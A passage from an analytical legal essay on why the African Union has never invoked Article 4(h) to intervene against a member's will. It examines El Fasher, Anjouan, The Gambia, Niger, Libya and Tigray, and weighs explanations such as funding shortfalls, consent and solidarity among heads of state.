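The clause covers both situations because it names the crimes without specifying who must commit them. The Pretoria Principles make this explicit, since a state meets their condition if it is either unable or unwilling to protect its people. Sudan could not protect El Fasher, so the Union formally had the power to act there, regardless of Burhan's view.

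His government did want the Union to act against the RSF. On 6 November 2025 a Sudanese diplomat asked the Union to take a stand against the foreign mercenaries fighting in El Fasher, and Sudan Tribune's *Sudan urges AU to act against mercenaries, designate RSF as terrorist group* (2025) reports that Sudan also asked it to list the RSF as a terrorist group. But in September 2024 the government had rejected the UN fact-finding mission's proposal for an impartial force. Such a force would have had to protect civilians from the army too, and the Union's own investigators had accused the army of widespread abuses.

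Khartoum's consent thus depended on what the troops were for. It would probably have welcomed foreign soldiers who fought the RSF, but they would have been fighting for one of the accused parties. It would have withheld consent for a neutral force throughout the country, and in that case Article 4(h) could have mattered. The Union would also have been in a better legal position than it was with Burundi. It regards Burhan's administration as the product of a coup, which makes it hard to treat his refusal as the Sudanese state's final decision. And because Sudan was suspended, it could not have voted in the Assembly against an intervention on its territory.

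Sudan's advance consent by treaty would not have got troops into El Fasher. In 2004 Khartoum could order its own forces to let the Union's observers through, but by 2025 the RSF controlled the ground around the city and Khartoum could not give it orders. The RSF is not a state and never ratified the Constitutive Act, so Sudan's consent did not oblige its fighters to let troops through. Even with Burhan's full support, soldiers sent to break the siege would have needed either the RSF's agreement or the strength to defeat it.

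*Protecting Civilians In Sudan*, a paper by Andemariam, Khair and Delbaere for the campaign group Avaaz, lists four obstacles that governments cite when they decline to send a protection force: the veto in the Security Council, the lack of state consent, the shortage of money and the absence of any peace to keep. For the Union, Article 4(h) was meant to deal with consent and, on the boldest reading, with the veto, but it could not provide money or a peace to keep. Neither Chatham House nor Djinnit and Wane name a country that would send soldiers to fight the RSF.

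Consent was therefore probably not what prevented an intervention at El Fasher. It might have become the obstacle later, if governments had found troops and money for an impartial force and Khartoum had refused to admit it. The Union never reached that point, because by February 2026 the PSC was no longer asking for the Commission's plan for protecting civilians, which might have included an estimate of how many soldiers such a force would need.

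## Comoros, The Gambia and Niger: force on other legal grounds

African states have sent troops against people holding power only when someone with a claim to govern the country asked them to. They did so in Comoros in 2008 and in The Gambia in 2017, and West African leaders threatened to in Niger in 2023. Nobody based these operations on Article 4(h), which would have fitted them poorly because refusing to leave office is not a war crime, genocide or a crime against humanity.

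### Anjouan, March 2008

Comoros consists of three small islands between Mozambique and Madagascar. Under its 2001 constitution, each island had its own president and the national presidency rotated among them. Mohamed Bacar, a former police chief, had seized power on the island of Anjouan in 2001. When his term as island president ended in 2007, he refused to leave. The national government postponed the island's election, but Bacar printed his own ballot papers, held the vote anyway and declared that he had won by a landslide. His gendarmes were better armed than the national troops and drove them off the island.

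The African Union tried mediation, then sanctions and a naval blockade. The Comorian president, Ahmed Sambi, asked for military help. In early February 2008 the African Union's Assembly, in its *Decision on the Situation in the Comoros*, asked "all Member States capable of doing so" to help his government restore its authority on Anjouan. The Assembly only encouraged its members to accept a government's invitation. Its decision mentions neither Article 4(h) nor Article 4(j), the provision for states that request help.

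Massey and Baker's *Comoros* (2009) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Tanzania assembled 450 soldiers and Sudan 350 on the neighbouring island of Mohéli. Libya transported the Sudanese, France transported the Tanzanians, and Senegal helped with the planning. On 25 March a mixed force of 450, under a Comorian commander, landed from five inflatable boats and took the two main towns against minimal resistance. Two Tanzanians drowned during the landing. World Politics Review's *African Union Mission to Topple Rebel Leader Goes Largely Unnoticed* reports a much larger force, of about 1,300 foreign and 400 Comorian troops, and a one-day fight. Bacar escaped by boat to Mayotte, a nearby island under French rule, and Anjouan elected a new president in June.

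In the African Union's *Communiqué of the 124th Meeting of the Peace and Security Council* (2008), the PSC expressed its satisfaction and thanked the four African countries for responding to the Comorian government's request. This was ad hoc consent in its simplest form, because Sambi led the recognised national government and Bacar claimed only an island, leaving no doubt who could invite foreign troops.

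South Africa opposed the landing and wanted mediation to continue. Its foreign minister, Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, objected that there was "no violence, no loss of life, no social unrest" on Anjouan. Seven years later, as chair of the AU Commission, she asked Burundi to accept 5,000 troops after a massacre. The Union's members had helped to remove Bacar from Anjouan, where by her account there had been no loss of life, but they would not send troops to Burundi without its government's agreement.

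The operation was also easy, because Bacar had at most 400 fighters. Massey and Baker report a suspicion that the Union chose Anjouan for a quick success after its troubles in Darfur and Somalia. Tanzania put its costs at $6 million, of which foreign donors paid nearly $5 million. Sudan had a further motive, because a successful African operation would support its argument that Africans should deal with Darfur.

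### The ECOWAS rules

West African governments have given broader advance consent to intervention than Article 4(h) provides. They founded ECOWAS in 1975 to promote trade, but it sent troops into Liberia's civil war in 1990 and has had a military role since. In December 1999 its leaders signed the *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention*, which sets out when the organisation may act inside a member state.

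| | Article 4(h) | ECOWAS Protocol of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | War crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity | Aggression or conflict; internal conflict that threatens a humanitarian disaster or regional peace; massive violations of human rights and the rule of law; the overthrow, or attempted overthrow, of an elected government; any other situation the Mediation and Security Council decides on |
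| Who decides | The Assembly of all heads of state and government | The Mediation and Security Council, with nine member states, or the full summit |
| Fewest votes needed | 37 of 55, if there is no consensus | Four in the Mediation and Security Council, if only six of the nine attend |
| Role of the United Nations | None in the text | ECOWAS must inform it of any military intervention |
| Notice to withdraw | One year, by leaving the Union | One year |

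The triggers in the Protocol start a "Mechanism" that includes mediators, fact-finding missions and a council of elders as well as force. The Mediation and Security Council chooses among these, so force is not automatic. The Council may "authorise all forms of intervention", but the Protocol does not expressly say that troops may enter against a government's will.

In *Writing the Script*, Hartmann and Striebinger (2015) read the ECOWAS protocol as allowing military intervention against the target country's will. The text mostly supports them. Article 26 lists a member state's request as only one of five ways to start the Mechanism, so ECOWAS can evidently act without one. But Article 38 has the organisation arrange troop transport "in consultation with the host country", which suggests that the drafters usually had a cooperative host in mind. The Constitutive Act is clearer, because Article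 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state and a separate provision covers requests.

The last trigger leaves the Protocol with almost no limit on its subject matter. A state that signs it accepts action in situations that nobody has yet described, and Johnston considers this kind of open-ended promise void. The trigger for coups is much narrower. Coups are also easier to verify than the three crimes in Article 4(h), since outsiders can usually tell within a day whether soldiers have removed an elected president. The coup trigger also appeals to presidents because it protects them from their own armies, whereas Article 4(h) could be used against them.

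### The Gambia, December 2016 to January 2017

Yahya Jammeh took power in The Gambia in a coup in 1994 and once told the BBC he would rule for a billion years if God willed it. On 1 December 2016 he lost a presidential election to Adama Barrow, with 39.6 per cent of the vote to Barrow's 43.3. He conceded on television the next day, but on 9 December he rejected the result and demanded a new election. In January he had promised the PSC that his country would fight a forced deployment in Burundi, and he now faced one in The Gambia.

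The PSC announced on 12 December that it would take "all necessary measures", the usual diplomatic phrase for military force, to ensure that Jammeh respected the result. ECOWAS leaders used the same phrase on 17 December and placed troops on standby, while the presidents of Nigeria and Ghana kept negotiating. On 13 January the PSC declared that the Union would stop recognising Jammeh as president on 19 January.

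Hartmann (2017) reports in *ECOWAS and the Restoration of Democracy in The Gambia* that troops began moving towards the border on 18 January, and that Senegalese and Nigerian forces set up a naval blockade. Barrow, who had fled to Senegal, took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Dakar on the afternoon of 19 January. The Security Council voted about two hours later, and the first soldiers then crossed the border.

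The planned force was 7,000 troops from Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana, Togo and Mali, according to the news report *West African military halt Gambia operation, issue Jammeh deadline*. ECOWAS stopped the advance almost at once for a last round of mediation. Jammeh left for Equatorial Guinea on 21 January, and Barrow returned five days later. ECOWAS troops did not have to fight the Gambian army, whose chief had already switched his support to Barrow.

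### What the Security Council approved

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 2337 (2017)*, which endorsed the decisions of ECOWAS and the African Union to recognise Barrow as president. The Council also expressed "full support" for ECOWAS in its commitment to ensure respect for the election result, "by political means first". An earlier draft had referred to "all necessary measures", but Senegal, which sponsored the resolution, dropped that wording before the vote (iNFOnews' *UN adopts resolution backing Gambia’s new President Barrow*).

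The word "first" could imply that ECOWAS might use other means later. Several Council members rejected that reading at the meeting, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Peace consolidation in West Africa* (2017). Uruguay said that authorisation must be "express, affirmative and prior" and that nothing in the resolution provided it. Bolivia wanted a separate resolution before any use of force, and Egypt also denied that the text endorsed enforcement. No member argued that the resolution authorised force. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nevertheless said that ECOWAS's decision had the Council's unanimous backing.

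The legal case for the operation therefore depended on Barrow's consent. Senegal told the Security Council that Barrow had appealed that day to ECOWAS, the African Union and the UN for help in upholding the will of the Gambian people. Senegal did not cite the 1999 Protocol. The resolution did not authorise force, but it supported the argument based on consent by confirming that Barrow was president and so the person who could invite troops.

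Some lawyers questioned whether Barrow's appeal made the intervention lawful, one objection being that he controlled no Gambian territory when he made it. Opinio Juris' *Crisis in The Gambia* (2017) suggests that an intervention at his request fits the rules on force "albeit imperfectly", while the same site's *The Post-Election Crisis in the Gambia* (2017) records one scholar's fear that it would join the list of "illegal, yet legitimate" interventions. Paul Williams, in the Global Observatory's *A New African Model of Coercion* (2017), knew of no earlier case in which foreign forces had installed an elected president who had never governed.

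The threats are harder to justify than the operation. When ECOWAS leaders first threatened force in December, Jammeh's term still had a month to run and Barrow was only president-elect, so he could not yet consent for the state. Hartmann thinks ECOWAS had a clear mandate, mainly because The Gambia had ratified its 2001 protocol on democracy, which provides for "zero tolerance" for power obtained unconstitutionally. Williams doubts that any African treaty can override the need for Security Council authorisation. If Williams is right, the threats were probably unlawful for a month, although the Council welcomed ECOWAS's December decisions in the resolution.

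### Niger, 2023

On 26 July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and detained him with his family. Four days later ECOWAS imposed sanctions and gave the junta one week to reinstate Bazoum or face military intervention. On 10 August, after the deadline had passed, ECOWAS announced that it was activating a standby force and that "no option is off the table", but it never sent the force.

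In 2017 most ECOWAS leaders had been elected, but by August 2023 soldiers ruled Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger. Mali and Burkina Faso, which both border Niger, warned on 1 August that they would treat an intervention in Niger as a declaration of war against them. An operation to reverse one coup could therefore have become a war with three armies, in a region where jihadist groups already controlled much of the countryside.

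ECOWAS also depended on Nigeria, which has the bloc's largest army and a long border with Niger. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, chaired ECOWAS and had led the threat, but the Nigerian Senate urged him to pursue a political solution. The African Union gave ECOWAS less support than it had over The Gambia. The PSC suspended Niger in August but only took note of the standby force, and asked the Commission to assess how deploying it would affect the economy and security.

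Bazoum was also in a worse position than Barrow because the junta held him prisoner, and an attack meant to restore him to office might have killed him. Niger is more than a hundred times the size of The Gambia, and its army had experience fighting insurgents.

In September 2023 the three military governments signed a mutual defence pact, the Alliance of Sahel States. On 28 January 2024 they announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately, complaining of its sanctions and foreign influence over it. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger the following month, while Bazoum was still in detention. ECOWAS held the three countries to the one-year notice period in its treaty, so their departure took effect on 29 January 2025. Two months later Tchiani began a five-year term as president.

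Any right to intervene that Niger had granted ECOWAS lasted for eighteen months after the coup, but ECOWAS did not use it. Its threat to intervene was meant to protect its rules on democracy, but helped drive out three of its fifteen members, which are no longer bound by those rules. The three governments stayed in the African Union when they left ECOWAS, so they remained bound by Article 4(h).

### Whether Niger had already consented

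Buchan and Tsagourias (2023) argue in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* that ECOWAS could lawfully have sent the force because Niger had consented when it joined ECOWAS and accepted the 1999 Protocol, which lists the overthrow of an elected government as a trigger. They add that Niger had agreed to let ECOWAS bodies decide whether a coup had taken place and how to respond. They regard the junta's objection as a "political gimmick" that did not withdraw Niger's consent.

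Their main opponent, Erika de Wet, holds that a state has a customary right to withdraw its consent to force at any time, so an intervention under a treaty also needs the government's agreement at the time. On this view, the junta's refusal would have made an intervention unlawful, at least if the junta could speak for Niger.

Buchan and Tsagourias base part of their answer on the ordinary law of treaties. The state itself consents to a treaty, so its consent does not lapse when the government changes. A state that regrets its consent can withdraw by the agreed procedure, but it remains bound until its notice period ends and cannot cancel one clause while keeping the rest of the treaty. They see no reason to treat clauses on force differently, and warn that governments might otherwise claim the same freedom to disregard any other important promise.

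They also infer from the International Court of Justice's judgment on Ugandan troops in Congo that a state must withdraw formal consent formally. This is reasonable, but they go too far when they add that the Court rejected withdrawal at will, since it let Congo withdraw its informal consent that way.

Buchan and Tsagourias compare the ECOWAS treaty to a constitution, because it creates institutions with their own powers and allows some decisions by majority vote. They argue that members' consent therefore lasts as long as their membership and covers later developments they could not have foreseen. In their view, this consent violates neither sovereignty nor equality, since making treaties is an exercise of sovereignty and the clause applies to every member.

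Their most persuasive argument is about the clause's purpose. Its drafters wanted to respond to atrocities and coups, and a government that has committed atrocities or seized power is unlikely to invite foreign troops to stop it. If ECOWAS always needs that government's permission, the clause adds nothing to an ordinary invitation. However, the law may not permit what the drafters wanted, even if that leaves the clause useless. The argument therefore helps to interpret the Protocol but does not prove that it is lawful.

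Unlike most lawyers, Buchan and Tsagourias deny that the ban on force is a peremptory norm. They add that even if it is, force used with a state's consent falls outside the ban, whether the state consents at the time or years earlier. They see no difference between the two, since both cover the same military action. Johnston and Corten would answer that earlier consent may not reflect the government's present will. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that the Security Council's power to use force comes from a treaty, the UN Charter.

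Buchan and Tsagourias apply the same reasoning to Article 53 of the Charter. They argue that ECOWAS would not need the Security Council's authorisation for an operation to which Niger had consented, because it would not be enforcement against Niger. The Protocol gives them some support, since it requires ECOWAS only to inform the UN. A 2005 African Union plan for its standby force is evidence against their view, because it commits the Union to seek the Council's authorisation for enforcement and the regional bodies to seek the Union's. They dismiss the plan as non-binding and confusingly worded.

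Their argument is weaker on state practice. They say that neither Burundi nor The Gambia proves that custom requires fresh consent, because governments also doubted that the situation in Burundi was grave enough, and there was an invitation in The Gambia. That is a fair point, but neither case shows states accepting force on the basis of a treaty alone. Birath (2024), in *How Africa Shapes International Law*, uses Liberia, Sierra Leone and The Gambia as case studies to argue that ECOWAS has established a legal practice of intervention based on prior consent or democratic legitimacy. The operations in Liberia and Sierra Leone began before the 1999 Protocol existed, and Senegal relied on Barrow's appeal for the operation in The Gambia.

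Buchan and Tsagourias also conclude that the African Union could have used Article 4(h) against the junta. They quote the clause as amended in 2003, which adds "a serious threat to legitimate order" as a ground for intervention, but that amendment is not in force. Under the text that binds Niger, a coup alone is not a ground for intervention, so this part of their argument fails. Their argument about ECOWAS does not depend on it.

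### Whether Bazoum could invite force

Ad hoc consent was another possible legal basis for force in Niger. Traditionally, the government that controls the territory gives consent for the state, and in Niger that was the junta. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that international practice now gives more weight to democratic legitimacy. They cite President Ahmed Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone, who fled a coup in 1997, asked ECOWAS for help and returned to power after Nigerian troops defeated the junta there. They also cite Barrow in The Gambia and France's 2013 intervention in Mali.

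Mali is a poor example, because its interim president owed his position to a settlement after a coup and still governed from the capital. Sierra Leone is a better one, although Nigeria also claimed self-defence there. The best evidence for Niger is that the Security Council, ECOWAS and the African Union continued to treat Bazoum as the legitimate president. Buchan and Tsagourias conclude that he could have invited any state, or the African Union under Article 4(j), to intervene.

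It is less clear that Bazoum consented to force. In *The Washington Post* on 3 August, he called on the United States and "the entire international community to help us restore our constitutional order". He did not mention troops, and valid consent has to be specific. Buchan and Tsagourias ask, without giving a firm answer, whether the context made this an implied request for force. They compare it with Barrow's similarly general appeal and with an agreement on border security that the International Court of Justice read as Congo's consent to Ugandan troops. The comparison with Barrow supports reading Bazoum's appeal as a request for force, but Barrow spoke with an ECOWAS force already at the border, so everyone knew what kind of help he meant.

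Bazoum's foreign minister, who was abroad, might have made a clearer request if Niger's constitution gave that office the authority. If the junta had then forced Bazoum to contradict his minister, the contradiction would not have counted, because consent and refusal must both be free. If Bazoum had refused freely, his refusal would have overridden the minister's request. Governments applying this rule would have had to judge what Bazoum really wanted while he was held prisoner.

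### Consent, weak opponents and willing neighbours

In both Comoros and The Gambia, a leader whom other states recognised asked for help at the time. Both opponents were weak. Anjouan had at most 400 fighters, and The Gambia had an army of roughly 1,000, with about 350 more soldiers abroad on UN missions. Other governments were also willing to send troops for their own reasons. Senegal surrounds The Gambia on land and resented Jammeh's support for rebels in its southern region of Casamance. Tanzania had family and historical ties with Comoros.

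Niger had a recognised president who wanted help, and its treaty commitments were at least as strong as The Gambia's. ECOWAS had faced a similar problem in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, when Laurent Gbagbo lost an election to Alassane Ouattara and refused to give up power. Hartmann explains that ECOWAS recognised Ouattara and threatened force, but Gbagbo had a well-trained army, Ghana refused to take part and Nigeria did not want to risk its soldiers. ECOWAS never sent a force, and Ivorian fighters loyal to Ouattara defeated Gbagbo in 2011 with the help of French and UN strikes on his heavy weapons. In both countries, a recognised leader's wish for help was not enough to make West African governments fight a strong army.

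The neighbours' own politics also mattered. Hartmann calculates that at the start of 2017 ECOWAS leaders other than Jammeh had been in office for an average of 5.7 years, compared with 13.2 in the East African Community, which includes Burundi. Williams makes the same contrast, noting that few West African presidents would have condemned themselves by condemning Jammeh.

These cases cannot show how much the invitation mattered by itself, because there has been no African case with a weak opponent and willing neighbours but no invitation. Without Barrow's invitation, Senegal might still have sent its troops and relied on the 1999 Protocol, but it had the invitation and used it as its legal argument before the Security Council.

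## Why the Assembly has never authorised an intervention

Article 4(h) has been in force since May 2001, but the PSC has never recommended that the Assembly use it. Any explanation therefore has to account for why proposals were never made, or were dropped before the heads of state could vote on them.

Some observers blame the self-interest of presidents, weak evidence, a slow procedure, the shortage of troops and money, or the need for Security Council approval. Others think the Union had little need for the clause, because governments usually let peacekeepers in or because the threat of intervention was enough. Nearly all of these explanations fit Burundi, so it is a poor test of them. Libya in 2011 is a better test because some of the usual obstacles were missing, and so is the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020, because the accused government was the Union's host.

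### Libya and Tigray

Protests against Muammar Gaddafi began in February 2011 and soon became an armed rebellion. On 10 March, as his forces advanced, the PSC rejected any foreign military intervention. It adopted a roadmap calling for an end to the fighting, access for humanitarian aid, protection for foreigners (including African migrants), and talks on political reform. A week later the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. South Africa, Nigeria and Gabon, the three African states on the Council, voted in favour.

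The Union kept to its plan, and a delegation took the roadmap to Tripoli on 10 April. Gaddafi accepted it, but the rebels in Benghazi rejected it the next day because it did not require him to leave. At its mid-year summit, the Assembly told members not to carry out the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant against him.

The Union's own institutions had warned it about the crimes. Perez-Leon-Acevedo notes that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights and the African Court referred to continuing and imminent atrocities in Benghazi and elsewhere. On 25 March the Court ordered Libya to take provisional measures. In June a UN inquiry attributed most of the war crimes and crimes against humanity to Gaddafi's forces. In 2012 it reported that the rebels who overthrew him had also committed such crimes, so the Union had some reason to worry about what would follow a military victory.

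The war in Tigray began in November 2020 between Ethiopia's government and the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that ruled the region. Eritrean troops fought on the government's side. The Union has its headquarters in Addis Ababa, so its staff depended on the accused government for visas and safety. Reuters reported in November that the AU Commission had dismissed its head of security, an Ethiopian, after Ethiopia's defence ministry accused him of disloyalty. Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, who then chaired the Union, sent three former presidents as envoys, but Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed would not negotiate. In December the Commission's chairperson, Moussa Faki Mahamat, publicly called the government's action legitimate.

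The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights opened an inquiry in June 2021, but Ethiopia demanded that it stop and kept the investigators out of Tigray. In September 2022 UN experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the government had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, and that Tigrayan forces had committed war crimes. The Union never threatened Ethiopia with Article 4(h), although Ethiopia had strongly supported the threat against Burundi. The Union's envoy, the former Nigerian president Olusegun Obasanjo, helped broker the agreement that ended the war in November 2022, and later estimated that up to 600,000 people had died.

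Having its headquarters in Addis Ababa probably made the Union more timid about intervening in Ethiopia. But Ethiopia also had one of the continent's largest armies, so the Union would have been very unlikely to attack it even if the headquarters had been in another country.

### Troops, transport and money

The Union's lack of means is the easiest explanation to document. Its Peace Fund, which supports mediation, conflict prevention and peace operations, held about $400 million in February 2026, according to the African Union's *AU Peace Fund Board of Trustees Reviews Financial Status* (2026). It had paid out $39 million in two and a half years. For 2026 the African Union kept a $15 million ceiling on what the fund could spend on the Commission's peace programmes and its crisis reserve. In 2015 the European Union funded allowances of more than $800 a month for each of Burundi's soldiers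 in Somalia. At that rate, allowances alone for 5,000 soldiers would cost at least $48 million a year, more than three times the ceiling.

Members were supposed to fill the fund themselves. In July 2016 the African Union decided to raise the $400 million from a 0.2 per cent levy on imports, according to its *Peace Fund* page. Amani Africa's *African Union's financing envoy calls for financing sovereignty* (2026) reports that only 17 states were applying the levy by 2025, one more than in 2018. Companies covered part of the shortfall. Daily Maverick's *The African Union's quest for peace* (2025) puts private contributions at 36 per cent of the total, and the African Export-Import Bank alone pledged $210 million over three years. International partners funded the Union's 2025 budget for peace support operations, which was $52.9 million.

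The fund may grow, as the Union's ministers have endorsed a new target of $1 billion, though Amani Africa found little enthusiasm among member states. In November 2026 Nigeria's finance minister proposed $10 billion over ten years, according to The Rio Times' *Nigeria Proposes US$10 Billion Peace Fund* (2026). The Union has not adopted the proposal, which is for 25 times the present fund. Late that month the fund's managers were still calling for a wider range of donors, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Strengthening the governance and sustainability of the African Union (AU) Peace Fund* (2026).

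Officials declared the African Standby Force fully operational in 2016, but it has never raised or deployed troops in the way its founders planned, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Can a new agreement fix the African Standby Force coordination gap*. Amani Africa's *Update on the Operationalisation of the African Standby Force (ASF)* (2026) reports that the force has a continental supply base at Douala in Cameroon, but that the regional depots are incomplete and it has too few aircraft to move troops quickly. The Union and the regional bodies that supply the contingents have also disagreed about who has authority over the troops. In February 2026 the Assembly adopted an agreement meant to settle this, but in August the PSC was still discussing how to carry it out.

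A lack of resources helps to explain the Union's caution over Burundi and El Fasher. It is also consistent with the Union's decisions to act in Comoros, where the operation was small, and in Somalia, where others paid. But it cannot explain why the Union objected to intervention in Libya even though NATO members were ready to supply the aircraft and the money. Nor does it explain why the Assembly has never formally found that the three crimes were taking place, which would cost almost nothing.

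The shortage is also partly a choice, since governments that wanted to be able to intervene could have applied their own levy. Current plans instead favour smaller missions. Amani Africa's *Review of African Unions Peace and Security Architecture in a New Era* argues that the standby force rested on the false assumptions that members would provide the resources and that the UN would reliably support African operations. It recommends that the Union leave large missions to the UN. In April 2026 the PSC called for "lean, targeted and time-bound missions". These are a sensible use of resources, but a lean mission cannot fight its way into a country whose army resists it.

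### Evidence and procedure

Better evidence did not change governments' behaviour in Darfur, Libya or Tigray, or at El Fasher, where the findings came from the Union's own human-rights body as well as from the UN. It should have done so if, as some governments say, they held back because they doubted that the crimes had reached the threshold in Article 4(h).

Doubt about the evidence is a plausible reason why the Assembly did not authorise an intervention in Burundi in January 2016, when the violence had eased and investigators had only preliminary results. Timing is a difficulty in other cases too. The UN experts on Ethiopia reported 22 months after the war began, about six weeks before it ended. But the UN's first report on Libya took less than four months, so investigators can work quickly when they have the backing.

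Because no body certifies the facts, honest doubt is hard to tell from an excuse. A president who does not want to intervene can always ask for more proof, and no institution can answer that the proof is sufficient. The PSC has also made poor use of the investigators it has. Perez-Leon-Acevedo writes that it apparently did not work closely with the African Commission's fact-finders on Darfur. A joint report by the Union and the UN on events there in 2013 partly made up for this, but three years later nobody had updated it.

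The procedure does not seem to be the main obstacle, although it has many stages and the accused government keeps its vote in the Assembly. No case has come far enough for that vote or the required majority of 37 to matter. Organisations with simpler rules have not intervened more readily either. ECOWAS can authorise intervention with as few as four votes, but it did not send troops to Niger. The PSC excludes parties to a conflict from its decisions, and it dropped the Burundi force without the Burundian delegation in the room.

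The later stages could still affect the earlier ones, because ambassadors may not recommend an intervention they expect presidents to reject. That seems likely in Burundi's case. If so, the ambassadors were responding to the presidents' opinions, and they would have got the same answer sooner under a shorter procedure.

Wataro's master's thesis, *African Union Intervention in the 2015 Burundi's Crisis* (2018), blames imprecise criteria, weak institutions, disunity among members, and their lack of commitment to the principle behind Article 4(h). Clearer criteria would help only with the first two problems.

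### The Security Council

If the Union has held back for fear of acting without the Security Council, we would expect it to ask for authorisation, fail to get it and give up. Burundi comes close to this. The PSC asked the Security Council for a resolution, but the Council only took note, and *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* says that the Union could not have sent the force without either the Council's approval or Burundi's consent.

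In Libya, by contrast, the Security Council authorised force and three African governments voted for it, but the Union still wanted negotiations. A member state that objected to NATO's role could have proposed an African operation under the same resolution, but the PSC did not pursue one. The Council's approval may be necessary, as most lawyers think, but the Union evidently did not treat it as a sufficient reason to intervene. In Darfur and El Fasher, the Union never asked for authorisation to use force against the government's will.

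### Presidents who might be next

The OAU's critics called its Assembly a "Heads of State Club" (quoted in Dyani-Mhango) because its members avoided criticising one another. If the habit survived into the Union, leaders would be likely to protect sitting presidents and treat rebels, coup leaders and election losers much less gently. They would also be likely to be most protective on issues where many of them have something to hide.

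This explanation fits more of the record than any other. The Union helped to remove a rebel from Anjouan and backed the removal of a president who had lost an election in The Gambia, but it asked the governments in Khartoum and Bujumbura for permission. It told members not to arrest Bashir or Gaddafi. It sent envoys to Ethiopia's prime minister and treated him with understanding. The relatively democratic leaders of West Africa were willing to threaten force in The Gambia, while several presidents who had stayed in office beyond the limits set by their constitutions were unwilling to do so in Burundi.

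The Union's inaction over El Fasher does not fit the theory of solidarity among rulers, because the main accused there was a paramilitary force that no president had reason to see as a colleague. One could reply that the presidents feared the precedent of sending troops against the wishes of Sudan's army. But if solidarity includes both protecting a government and failing to protect civilians from its enemies, the theory can explain any inaction.

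El Fasher lacked an army willing to fight the RSF. The African operations that did go ahead each had a government with its own reasons to take part, such as Senegal in The Gambia and Tanzania in Comoros. Article 4(h) gives the right to intervene to the Union as a whole, so a neighbour with a strong interest has to persuade 36 other governments that have little interest in paying for the operation. Solidarity among rulers and the lack of a willing army reinforce each other, and together they explain better than either does alone why the Assembly authorised no intervention in Burundi, Darfur, Tigray or El Fasher.

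Libya needs a further explanation, because outside powers were willing to send forces. The Union objected both to foreign control of the operation and to the use of force against a president. African governments could reasonably distrust NATO's intentions, but they still failed to offer Libyan civilians any alternative protection.

### Peacekeepers with permission

Most African-led missions have gone where a recognised authority agreed to receive them. A map in the Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 182* (2026) marks past missions in Burundi, Darfur, Comoros, Somalia, Mali and the Central African Republic. Consent makes a mission much easier, because the soldiers do not have to defeat the national army before protecting anyone. With consent, the Union also avoids the argument over Article 53 of the UN Charter.

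This explains why Article 4(h) has no part in the Union's ordinary peacekeeping, but not why the Union holds back when a government refuses. If the Union sought consent only because it makes missions easier, it would sometimes intervene without it. But it sent no troops to Burundi after the government refused a force of 5,000, and it waited while Ethiopia refused even mediation for much of the war.

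Getting a host government's permission also means accepting limits on the mission. The observers in Darfur, for example, could not disarm the government's militias. Counting successful agreements with host governments therefore overstates how much consent helped the people under attack.

### Whether the threat is enough

Article 4(h) could be deterring atrocities even though the Assembly has never used it, because successful deterrence leaves nothing to intervene against. Cabinet papers or testimony from officials might show that a government called off an attack because it feared intervention. It would also be evidence of deterrence if violence in more than one country fell further after the PSC invoked Article 4(h) than after it issued an ordinary condemnation. Researchers could also compare atrocities before and after 2001, but so much else changed in Africa over those years that the comparison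 would be weak. Nearly every African state is a member of the African Union, so there is no good control group.

If the Union relied on the threat of intervention, it would keep its forces ready and repeat the threat when a new case arose. The PSC has made the threat once in a quarter of a century, over Burundi, and then dropped it. A senior Commission official told the International Crisis Group, "we have embarrassed the continent". *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis* found that the Commission and the PSC then turned away from Burundi to avoid further embarrassment. They have not used the threat over Ethiopia or Sudan.

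The ultimatum to Burundi in December 2015 probably sped up the peace talks, so Article 4(h) had some force while nobody knew whether the Union would carry out its threat. Governments since then have seen that the Union did not intervene. On this evidence, the article has fallen into disuse, and a claim that it still deters governments would need a more recent case in which it did.

### Why governments signed

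Even if few leaders wanted to use the clause, all of them accepted it. *Explaining the Clash and Accommodation of Interests of Major Actors in the Creation of the African Union* (Tieku 2004) traces the Union to a bargain among leaders with different aims. Gaddafi wanted a continental government. Obasanjo, then president of Nigeria, wanted the organisation to take on security and governance, and Thabo Mbeki of South Africa wanted to improve Africa's standing in the world. On this account, governments accepted the clause as part of a package. A government that disliked Article 4(h) could in practice refuse it only by staying out of the continent's main organisation.

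Some leaders were clearly sincere about allowing intervention. At the 1998 OAU summit, Nelson Mandela told his colleagues that they could not use sovereignty to deny others the right and duty to intervene when "people are being slaughtered to protect tyranny" (quoted in Dyani-Mhango). The Rwandan genocide had happened four years earlier, and a president could sincerely want a power to stop the next genocide without imagining that it might be used against him.

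Andrew Moravcsik's *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000) offers a more general theory of why governments bind themselves. He studied the European human-rights convention and found that new democracies were its keenest supporters, because they wanted outside judges to make it harder for a future dictator to undo their work. Obasanjo's Nigeria, which had left military rule in 1999, fits this theory well, but Gaddafi's Libya and the many other authoritarian governments that ratified the Act do not.

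Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) may help explain why governments accepted Article 4(h). It found that ratifying human rights treaties was often not associated with better conduct, and suggested that governments can earn credit for signing when nobody is likely to enforce the terms. African leaders were making other bold commitments at the time. According to Amani Africa, declarations of 2000 and 2002 committed them to an "inviolate limitation" on how long elected leaders could stay in office, but Yoweri Museveni had Uganda's term limits removed in 2005.

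The voting rule made Article 4(h) even safer to sign. Each president knew that an intervention would need the support of two-thirds of his colleagues, and most could expect to have enough allies to block one. This is an inference from the treaty and the speed of ratification, because the leaders left no record of their reasoning. If it is correct, the rule that reassured governments enough to join also made the clause unlikely to be used.

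### Proposed reforms

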